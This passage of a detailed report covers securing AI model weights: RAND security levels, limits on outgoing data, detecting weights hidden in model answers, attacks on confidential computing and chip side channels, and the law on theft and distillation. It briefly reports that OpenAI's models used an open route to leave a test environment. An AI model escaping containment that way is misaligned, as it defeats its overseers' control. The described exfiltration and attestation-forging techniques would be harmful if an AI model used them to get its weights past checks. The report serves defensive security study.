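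The levels summarise expert opinion rather than the results of attacks on real systems built to each standard. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the top two. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national-security agencies.

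### Extensions in 2026

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to training methods, with 44 attack routes and five further levels. A company first protects its weights and then adds measures for its methods. It might choose level 4 for weights and level 2 for methods if it thinks spies are more interested in the weights. Methods are harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. The researchers' main recommendation is to divide knowledge of each method so that few employees know all of it.

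Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a first draft of the requirements for level 5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to a non-profit task force that works with security staff from AI companies and wants level 5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. The draft focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

The draft's main example is a company whose models do most of its AI research, so its best model is worth more used internally than sold. The network in the draft has no connection to the outside world, so it can't serve paying customers directly. A provider that rented out the same model would still need a less isolated copy.

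### Fewer people, programs and copies

At level 3, even authorised employees can't read the weights directly. A researcher uses a program that takes an input, runs the model and returns the output. For further training, a second program takes corrections to the output and passes them back through the model. These programs must do very little. If one returned even a single weight of the user's choice, someone could run it repeatedly to get them all.

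RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 use an isolated machine with direct access to the weights, and at most 20 copy them. Some experts said weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable.

Requiring approval from two people stops a disloyal employee, or a thief with one stolen login, from changing the code that handles the weights. It fails if the thief has two logins, as the attacker did in the October attack on LiteLLM. RAND's level 4 adds a delay, such as 24 hours, before a change takes effect, so that others have time to notice a change proposed and approved overnight.

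A provider can also restrict a machine to approved software. An intruder then can't run his own copying program, although he may be able to misuse an approved one.

Separate networks keep an intruder who breaks into an office computer away from the weights. In the SL5 draft, the machines that hold the most capable models form a "weight enclave" within a larger isolated network where researchers work. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. The draft requires traffic between sites to pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

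Encryption makes stored copies useless to a thief who can't get the key. A provider can keep the key in a hardware security module, a device that uses the key internally without revealing it. Servers have to request decryption from the module, which can reject requests from unapproved machines and log every request. The employee backups that Microsoft exposed by mistake contained secret keys, which is possible only when people store keys as ordinary files.

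None of this protects the weights while the model runs, because the chips have to decrypt them first.

### Limiting outgoing data

Model weights are large, so limiting how fast data can leave the network makes theft easier to stop. A terabyte takes about 28 hours to copy at 10 megabytes a second but about 116 days at 100 kilobytes a second, which gives the security team more time to notice. A limit built into a cable or network device holds even if an intruder controls all the software behind it.

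A thief may not need the full terabyte. Models often store each weight in 16 bits but still work fairly well with four, which cuts the size to a quarter. RAND also warns that stealing a quarter of the weights could be dangerous if the model is built from many specialised parts and uses only some of them for each token.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full model, 1 terabyte | Four-bit copy, 250 gigabytes | A quarter of that copy |
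|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 29 days | 7 days |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 71 years | 18 years |

RAND therefore recommends setting limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. Its example limit for researchers who run their own code on the weights is the lowest rate in the table. RAND also suggests a more flexible quota of one gigabyte a month for each researcher, for at most 50 accounts. An attacker with one stolen account would need 83 years to copy out a terabyte. With all 50 accounts, it would take 20 months, or five months for a four-bit copy.

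A limit on the rate of outgoing data has to cover all exits combined. If 10,000 servers could each send 100 kilobytes a second, a thief who controlled them all could remove a terabyte in about 17 minutes.

For level 4, RAND suggests limiting the data that leaves a protected site each year to about 5% of the size of the weights. For a terabyte of weights, this allows 1.6 kilobytes, or roughly 400 tokens of text, a second. A few busy coding assistants could use all of that, so a large public service couldn't operate within the limit. The experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some considered it very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

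The SL5 draft tries to make the limit workable by reducing the data that has to leave the enclave. Its control on outgoing data, *Prevent Exfiltration*, suggests removing the model's reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them, and moving programs that need a lot of data into the enclave. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. The control relies on the weights being much larger than the useful output. If they aren't, the company needs other protection.

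### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A commercial service must send out large amounts of text, so a thief who controls one of its servers can get around limits on outgoing data by hiding the weights in the model's answers and collecting them as a customer. For example, he might make the server write "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1. Both words fit the sentence, so a reader or an ordinary filter would notice nothing.

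Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, detect weight exfiltration by repeating the choice of each token. A model gives every possible token a probability and uses a random number to choose one. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for "big", 0.3 for "large" and 0.2 for "huge". One common method chooses "big" for a random number below 0.5, "large" from 0.5 to 0.8 and "huge" above that. If the number is 0.62, an uncompromised server will output "large". A second, isolated computer that has the number can repeat the calculation and flag any other word.

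Small rounding differences between computers complicate the check. If the random number is 0.4999999, one uncompromised machine might choose "big" and another "large", so the checker has to accept both. A thief can still hide data in these near-ties, but they are rare. For the largest model tested, with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing traffic to hide data.

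If a service sent out a terabyte of answers a day, this defence would extend the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200. Stealing a four-bit copy would take about 50 days. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in its summary but 0.01% in its main text. Among a million honest items, the first rate would produce up to 10,000 false alarms and the second would produce 100.

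Checking an answer takes less computing time than producing it, because the checker already has all the tokens and can process them together. The same check can reveal programming errors or a substituted model, such as the one an intruder installed at Prime Intellect. But it can't stop a theft through a backup or some other connection, and it doesn't help if the model's normal output reveals its weights. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses the same problem with statistical tests that a provider can check at any time without raising the false-alarm rate.

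### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing tries to protect the weights from whoever controls the machine, including a cloud company's own administrators. It works roughly as follows:

1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each processor.
2. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts whatever that area stores in memory.
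3. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the code loaded there and signs it with a key that can be traced to the maker. This signed statement is an attestation.
4. The model's owner checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved code.
5. If both are correct, the owner sends the key that decrypts the weights directly to the protected area.
6. The code decrypts the weights, runs the model and lets only the answers out.

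If an administrator changes the code to copy the weights, the code's fingerprint also changes, so the owner withholds the key. But approved code that has a flaw still passes attestation, and the weights may leak. RAND therefore wants this code to be simple, audited and unable to output anything except the model's answers.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step for protecting weights, though it was not ready for general use in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in a 2026 draft paper. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which many developers use for AI, rely on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code. If an attacker defeats that protection, the AI chip's protection may fail too. An attacker might also combine several approved operations to leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC,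 a 2024 research design in which the AI chip protects its own memory without trusting the main processor.

### Attacks on the memory connection

Data travels between a server's processor and its memory modules along wires called the memory bus. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *TEE.fail*, used less than $1,000 worth of equipment to build a device that fits between a memory module and the motherboard and records this traffic. The processor encrypts the data, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so the researchers could see when a value recurred. They worked out the processor's secret signing key by watching these repetitions while it signed something.

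The researchers extracted attestation keys from current Intel servers. With such a key, an attacker can sign a false statement that an unprotected computer is running approved code. The owner then completes step 5 and sends the attacker the key to the weights. The researchers also used forged attestations to make AI programs appear to run under Nvidia's protection when they did not. On AMD servers, they recovered signing keys from ordinary software inside the protected area.

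*Battering RAM*, a separate 2025 project, used a device that cost about $50 and worked on an older type of memory. The device secretly redirected the processor to addresses the attacker controlled.

Both attacks require someone to open the server and insert hardware, and *TEE.fail* also requires administrator control. A thief on the internet can't do this, but a data-centre employee or a government with access to the building might. Confidential computing is therefore weakest against the attackers RAND recommends using it to stop. Intel and AMD responded that their products weren't designed to withstand such physical attacks. Encrypting the same data differently each time would hide the repetitions, but it would use more memory and run more slowly. Until chip makers do that, confidential computing depends on physical security such as guards and locked racks.

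### Reading a model from a chip's signals

The electric current in a chip changes slightly with the numbers the chip processes, and this changes the magnetic field around it. An attacker with a probe can record these changes and compare them with the changes each possible weight would produce.

For example, suppose the signal grows with the number of ones in a result written in binary, and the attacker thinks a weight is either 3 or 5. He sends the inputs 1, 2 and 3. A weight of 3 gives 3, 6 and 9, which are 11, 110 and 1001 in binary and have two ones each. A weight of 5 gives 5, 10 and 15, or 101, 1010 and 1111, so the last result has four ones. If the signal jumps at the third input, the weight is 5. Real signals are very noisy, so the attacker has to average many recordings.

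In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used this kind of comparison to recover weights from neural networks on Nvidia's Jetson modules, small computers for robots and cameras.

*TPUXtract*, by a team at North Carolina State University, describes an attack on Google's Edge TPU, a small chip. The team placed a probe near the chip and identified a network's structure with up to 99.91% accuracy. The method recovers the architecture, such as the type and size of each layer, but not the weights, so the percentage doesn't measure how much of a model was copied. PYMNTS's *AI Signal Vulnerability May Invite Model Theft* nevertheless presents the method as a way to extract AI models.

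| Attack | Equipment | Target | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Electromagnetic probe | Nvidia Jetson modules | Weights |
| TPUXtract | Electromagnetic probe | Google Edge TPU | Architecture |
| Battering RAM | $50 device on the memory bus | Intel and AMD servers with older memory | Access to protected memory on Intel, false attestation on AMD |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 of equipment on the memory bus | Intel and AMD servers with newer memory | Signing keys, including keys for attestation |

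Attacks with probes are a realistic danger for a company that sells devices with a model inside, since a thief can buy a device and study it at home. They are much less of a danger to a large language model, which runs on many connected chips in a guarded building while it handles many customers' requests. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible such attacks are. The SL5 draft calls for shielded racks and rooms anyway, because a state might have better equipment than university researchers.

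### Protecting the training pipeline

The training pipeline needs protection against tampering as well as theft. A digital signature lets a machine check that a model hasn't changed since its developer approved it. The developer's software calculates a short fingerprint of every file and signs the list of fingerprints with a secret key. If someone changes one weight in the toy model from 2 to 2.1, the file's fingerprint no longer matches the signed one, and the platform can refuse to load the file.

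A check of this kind would have stopped Hawkins from replacing a model on Amazon's SageMaker if the platform had kept the developer's public key where he couldn't change it. It might not have helped Prime Intellect, where the intruder reportedly had administrator access and could have turned the check off. It also doesn't prevent theft, because a signed model still works after it is stolen.

Developers can sign training data in the same way. The bank in the earlier example could sign its payment records after reviewing the "fraud" labels, and the training job would reject any that had been altered. But the signature can't show whether the labels were right to begin with. The SL5 draft calls for companies to hold all outside data in a separate area until software and people have examined it, but acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably detect carefully poisoned data.

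A record of origin shows which code, data and build system produced a file. SLSA, a widely used framework for such records, sets several levels of proof. Users who required a record from the official build system would have rejected the malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026, but not the malicious version in October, because the official system built it. RAND had warned that SLSA doesn't guarantee that the source code isn't malicious and doesn't cover the other packages a program depends on.

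Isolation limits what one training job can reach. The platform can run each customer's job on its own machine or behind a strong software barrier, block the job's connections to internal services, and give the job a temporary login for only the data it needs. These measures address the flaws that Wiz found at SAP and Hugging Face. They are less useful against a thief who has the customer's login.

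A platform that accepted only safe file formats, such as safetensors, would have stopped the pickle attacks that Hawkins and Wiz demonstrated.

Controlling suppliers means knowing which outside software and companies the pipeline depends on, fixing exact software versions, and limiting what each supplier can see. LiteLLM's developers could have avoided the poisoned version of Trivy by specifying an exact copy of the tool instead of a label that attackers could move. An AI developer could have lost less at Mercor by sending it less information about its projects, but this would have made the experts' work harder. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict review, because they include so much outside code.

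Hawkins also recommends simpler measures, such as giving engineers separate accounts for training systems, setting tokens to expire, accepting connections only from known addresses, and deleting old versions of models. An expiry date would limit the use of BigML keys that customers publish by mistake. Deleting old versions leaves a thief fewer copies to find. Shutting down idle computers also saves money.

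### What providers say they do

Anthropic introduced stronger protection with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It described more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to weights, lists of permitted software, and "preliminary" limits on outgoing data. Setting the limits had also forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

According to its October 2026 roadmap, Anthropic has since built a prototype that checks whether answers to real customers came from a particular set of weights. To develop it, the company began signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems, which revealed one rare and harmless error. It has also tried doing its main research work in environments without outside connections, and plans to run some models in isolation soon. It had not given these environments equally strong physical security.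 It aims to complete most of a longer list of security improvements by July 2027.

OpenAI said in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) that access to its research models' weights required approval from several people. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had added fingerprint checks, kept some technology on offline computers and blocked internet connections by default. At least one route to the internet was still open a year later, when OpenAI's own models used it to leave a test environment on their way to Hugging Face.

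Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses RAND's scale. It recommends protection in line with level 2 for models that reach its first thresholds for dangerous abilities, and level 4 for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations are tied to future abilities and don't show what level Google has reached.

Microsoft has offered customers confidential computing on Nvidia chips since 2024, which gives them some protection against Microsoft's own administrators. This doesn't mean Microsoft uses it for all the models it hosts. IBM has signed its Granite models since version 4, released in October 2025. The signatures protect users from altered copies, but they don't protect IBM from theft, since anyone can download the models.

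Outsiders can verify little of this. An auditor can certify that a company follows certain procedures, but not that it would withstand a skilled intruder. None of the five companies appears to have published an independent test against RAND's levels. Anthropic removes details from the public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, and gives the full version to its employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company.

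The LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* measures Anthropic's security against the company's own policy. That policy said its stronger protection should stop most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate espionage teams, but not sophisticated insiders or employees working for a state. The post notes that corporate espionage teams would include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Some of these companies run the data centres that hold Claude's weights, so their employees could have the physical access that the memory-bus attacks need. The post gives good reason to doubt that Anthropic is meeting its commitments, but no evidence that anyone has taken the weights.

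### The cost in research speed

Strict limits on access interfere with some of the most useful research. RAND notes that many tools for debugging a model or studying how it works internally need to read all the weights. A company at level 3 would have to rebuild these tools or move the work to an isolated room. Delays also accumulate when each change to the protected code must wait 24 hours to take effect, so ten changes made one after another take at least ten days.

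Developers would like to spread large training jobs over several data centres, but Level 5 could make this difficult because the centres have to exchange updates constantly. The SL5 draft allows only a small flow of data out of each enclave, so the updates might have to travel by courier on encrypted disks. The draft suggests daily exchanges for some kinds of training, but calls the idea speculative and says that training across several sites may not be feasible.

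Protecting methods is likely to disrupt daily work even more. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the top two levels may require shielded offices, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Engineers who can't discuss their work may repeat one another's mistakes.

In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, by which time it thought powerful AI might exist. It delayed its isolation experiment by more than four months to work on general security improvements. It has since built prototypes, mainly to measure lost productivity, but hasn't published any figures.

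The policy behind these plans has also become more flexible. Anthropic's original version required stricter safeguards whenever a model crossed a set level of ability. Since February 2026, the company has stated much of its planned security work as public goals that it may revise. This lets it choose quicker improvements over a slow and expensive project, but also lets it put off measures that would slow its research while competitors continue theirs.

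Thiergart and colleagues propose preparing early so that a company can switch to security level 5 within six months of deciding to. Secure buildings and suitable chips take years to plan, so much of the expense comes before anyone knows whether the company will need them. Nevo argues for a national effort in the United States in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Government help could spread the cost and give companies access to vetting and intelligence they can't get on their own.

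## What the law forbids and what it can recover

Breaking into a provider's computers is a crime in almost every country, so a company has a clear case against a thief who copies its model's weights, if it can find the thief. The law is much less settled when a competitor buys a model's answers and trains its own model on them.

### Break-ins, stolen keys and insiders

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against computer break-ins, forbids taking information from a computer without authorisation, which covers guessed passwords, planted software and stolen API keys. Victims can also sue if they lose at least $5,000 in a year, and the cost of investigating the break-in counts toward that amount. Microsoft relied on this act, among other laws, in its suit over stolen Azure keys.

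The act is less useful against employees. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money hadn't broken the act, because his job gave him access to the database. An engineer who copies files that his job lets him open is in much the same position. Prosecutors therefore charged Ding and Xu under trade-secret law.

### The elements of a trade-secret claim

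Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, an owner has to prove three things:

- It took reasonable measures to keep the information secret.
- The information is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily work it out by proper means.
- The defendant acquired it by improper means, or used or disclosed it knowing that somebody had.

Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering, which is working out how a product functions by studying it.

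| | Weights | Hidden reasoning | Ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the provider keep it secret? | Yes, if it restricts access | Yes, though customers have extracted some | No, it sells them |
| Is it valuable because it is secret? | Yes, since a rival could run the model | Probably, since it helps rivals train theirs | Hard to argue |
| What would be improper? | Breaking in, or copying by an employee | Perhaps tricking the model into printing it | Perhaps using false accounts |

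Even the weights of a simple model may fail the test. A defendant could argue that those of a small logistic regression are readily ascertainable, since a few dozen queries reveal them. Extraction through an API destroys trade-secret protection if the attacker publishes the result. If the attacker keeps it private, the owner may still have a secret that it can enforce against everyone else. CMS told its clients in 2018, more broadly, that extraction through an API destroys the protection. It suggested patents as an alternative, which can give up to 20 years' protection but require the owner to disclose how the invention works.

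### Distillation through paid accounts

Copyright gives a provider little help. In the United States it protects only what a human author created, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. The US Copyright Office had concluded two months earlier that writing a prompt does not normally make someone the author of the answer. OpenAI's terms also assign any rights the company has in an answer to the customer, so even a protected answer would not usually belong to OpenAI.

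Two other rulings in 2025 reached different conclusions about training AI on copyrighted text. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a judge held that Ross had infringed copyright by using a rival's summaries of legal rulings to train a competing search tool. Ross appealed. The decision helps providers argue against copying by competitors, but people, not a model, had written those summaries. In a case that authors brought against Anthropic, another judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. A distiller that had paid for a model's answers could cite the ruling on lawfully bought books.

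Trade-secret law offers providers a better argument. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a hired programmer used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a website where anyone could request one. The appeals court held in 2020 that taking so many could be improper even though each quote was public, and in 2024 it upheld a finding of liability. A provider could similarly argue that millions of exchanges reveal something that a single answer doesn't. The distiller would reply that the bot copied much of an existing secret database, while a student model is trained on newly generated text and never receives the teacher's weights. It would also argue that its method is lawful reverse engineering.

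False accounts weaken that defence, because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means. OpenEvidence, which makes a medical chatbot, made a similar argument when it sued its competitor Pathway Medical in 2025. It alleged that someone at Pathway had logged in with another medical professional's identification number and tricked the chatbot into revealing its hidden instructions. This claim was easier to make than one over ordinary answers, because OpenEvidence had tried to keep the instructions secret.

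Lawyers also disagree about whether using false accounts violates the computer-fraud act. After *Van Buren*, breaking a website's terms is probably not enough, and since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute for that alone. But in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook after a written warning and a technical block. A distiller that opens new accounts after a ban looks more like Power than like a customer who only ignored the terms. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* considers the computer-fraud act potentially a more direct fit than trade-secret law, and calls it a "novel question" whether extracted outputs are trade secrets.

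Prosecutors might also charge wire fraud. In *Kousisis v. United States* (May 2025), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a contractor who had lied to win painting work, although he argued that his customer got the work it paid for. Prosecutors could make a similar case against a distiller that pays full price but lies about who it is. A court would first have to decide whether access to a model, or the model's answers, counts as property.

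### Contract and the problem of damages

The easiest claim to understand is breach of contract. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, so a distiller that accepts those terms and does so anyway has broken them. But a company that buys transcripts from a reseller may never have accepted the terms.

A customer's promise to follow the terms of use may also be unenforceable. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue that these terms are legally weak because providers own little or no copyright in what they are trying to control. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce a contract that does the same job as copyright. In 2022 an appeals court rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had broken its terms by copying its transcriptions. Other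 courts have enforced similar terms, reasoning that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who agree to it.

A provider that won its case would still have to prove its losses. Contract damages are meant to put the provider where it would have been if the customer had kept the promise. If Alibaba had obeyed Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers, Anthropic would have sold it nothing, so the sales to Alibaba are not a loss. Anthropic would need to show that it lost other customers to a model that Anthropic's answers had improved. Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), a Chinese business site's account of the legal debate, identifies the same difficulty in trade-secret cases, where it is hard to connect particular outputs with a competitor's abilities. But trade-secret law also lets an owner claim the thief's gains, such as saved research costs, and a court can double the award if the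 thief acted wilfully.

### Enforcement against a company abroad

American trade-secret law can reach a foreign company if part of the misappropriation took place in the United States. In 2024 an appeals court applied this rule to the Chinese radio maker Hytera, which had marketed products containing Motorola's secrets at American trade shows, and allowed Motorola to recover for sales in other countries too. A provider has a starting point for the same argument against anyone who distilled its model by sending queries to American servers.

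Collecting the money is harder, because China and the United States have no treaty that requires their courts to enforce each other's judgments. A provider would therefore look for property outside China. Alibaba has American investors and operations, as Anthropic pointed out to lawmakers, but a smaller developer may have nothing there to seize. Criminal charges are also hard to enforce, since the United States can't normally arrest people who stay in China.

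A provider could sue in China instead. In March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled that the company behind the photo app B612 had competed unfairly by using the structure and parameters of a Douyin model that turns pictures of people into cartoons. This suggests Chinese courts will protect a model's structure and parameters from copying. The ruling doesn't settle how they would treat a model trained on another model's answers, and Chinese trade-secret rules also allow reverse engineering.

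### The White House memorandum and the State Department's warning

In a memorandum to federal agencies (NSTM-4) on 23 April 2026, the White House science office accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The administration promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop good defensive practices and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. According to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*, the memorandum was a policy statement rather than a binding rule and announced no sanctions. Uren mocked the last promise as a commitment to explore measures without taking any.

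The State Department then sent a cable telling American diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Its stated aims, quoted in Collins's *‘Extraction and distillation’*, were to warn of the risks of using distilled models and prepare for "potential follow-up". In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships could include help with vetting staff and protecting data centres.

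Companies also want to know how much information they may share with one another, because exchanges between competitors can break antitrust law. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that sharing the signs of a fraudulent account network would probably be lawful, but that cautious company lawyers will block it until regulators publish guidance saying so. Regulators published such guidance for ordinary cybersecurity in 2014.

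### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The bill H.R. 8283 would have the government identify foreign distillers and the resellers who supply them, and publish a list of the distillers. Officials would then decide whether to put them on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. The president could also freeze their American property.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced on 15 April, defines an attack broadly. The definition covers unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model, if the person doing it gets round access controls, uses false credentials or breaks terms that forbid such training. A breach of terms is therefore enough, even without fraud. Officials may infer the purpose from the volume, pattern and timing of the queries. Although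 the bill is aimed mainly at China and Russia, it also makes any foreign company that carries out such an attack an "entity of concern", so a French start-up could qualify.

Critics quoted in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) object that private terms differ between companies and can change at any time. They want the bill to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also fear that the public list would depend on AI companies' own accusations, and want the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each name. This would be a sensible addition, given the errors in the September advisory.

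The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to none on 22 April, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated the cost at $35 million up to 2031. Only the committee had passed the bill when Huxiu reported in July that the House had done so. The bill was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it. Congress may attach it to the annual defence bill.

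The AI Cyber Defense Act, a milder proposal from October, would have the US standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance against distillation. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack, Johnson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

### Sanctions and export controls

By mid-October 2026, the United States had not put any Chinese company on the Entity List for distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Zhipu was already on the list for other reasons. Uren reports that officials had planned in June to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, but held back to avoid a dispute with Beijing. The October sanctions on Zhisuan concerned Ding's theft of Google's files.

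The Commerce Department has acted on chips instead. Since 19 November, a new rule has required licences in order to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of advanced American computing power in other countries' data centres. The rule doesn't forbid distillation, but a distiller needs computers to train its student model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who said that Zhipu's next large model was late partly because of American companies' defences against distillation. They also said Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its computing power abroad. If they are right, technical defences have already slowed one Chinese developer, and the chip rule may do more to slow Chinese developers than any lawsuit has so far.

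### China's legal objections

China's commerce ministry says the accusations have no basis in fact or law. In a statement of 9 September, published in Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), it also accused some American companies of abusing a strong market position by imposing broad regional restrictions on users, and said the US agencies were officially supporting these unfair contract terms. It objected to security agencies intervening in what it considers a commercial matter, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies.

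The objection to the terms has some force where a breach of contract alone could lead to sanctions, as under H.R. 8283. It is weaker as a defence for using false identities, because a company that thinks a contract is unfair can challenge it openly.

Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) adds that there is no clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property. It also accuses American companies of distilling Chinese models, but its main example is poor. The American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which it did not need to distil because Moonshot had published the weights for others to use.

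### Legal duties to protect weights

Trade-secret law rewards companies for protecting their model weights but doesn't require it. A few newer laws do require it, because stolen weights could help someone cause a catastrophe.

| Law | Who has to comply | What it requires for weights | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
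| California's SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A published plan, which the developer must follow, describing how it secures unreleased weights | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, on similar terms | A similar published plan | January 2027 |

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, lets providers show that they meet the European standard. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories must state which attackers their security should stop. These must include outside criminals and disloyal insiders, a requirement roughly equivalent to RAND's level 3. The code calls for a register of every place that holds a copy of the weights, encryption of stored copies, protection of weights in use, and outside security reviews. A model is exempt if anyone can already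 download a better one.

Providers can choose whether to follow the code, but they must meet the legal duty behind it. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer with a weak plan could comply by describing it honestly and following it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

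The rules on reporting a theft differ even more. Signatories of the EU code have five days to report a serious security breach, including the loss of a model's weights. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California allows 15 days, but its definition of an incident covers stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. That rule would not require a developer to tell the state if its weights went to a competitor that quietly ran them.
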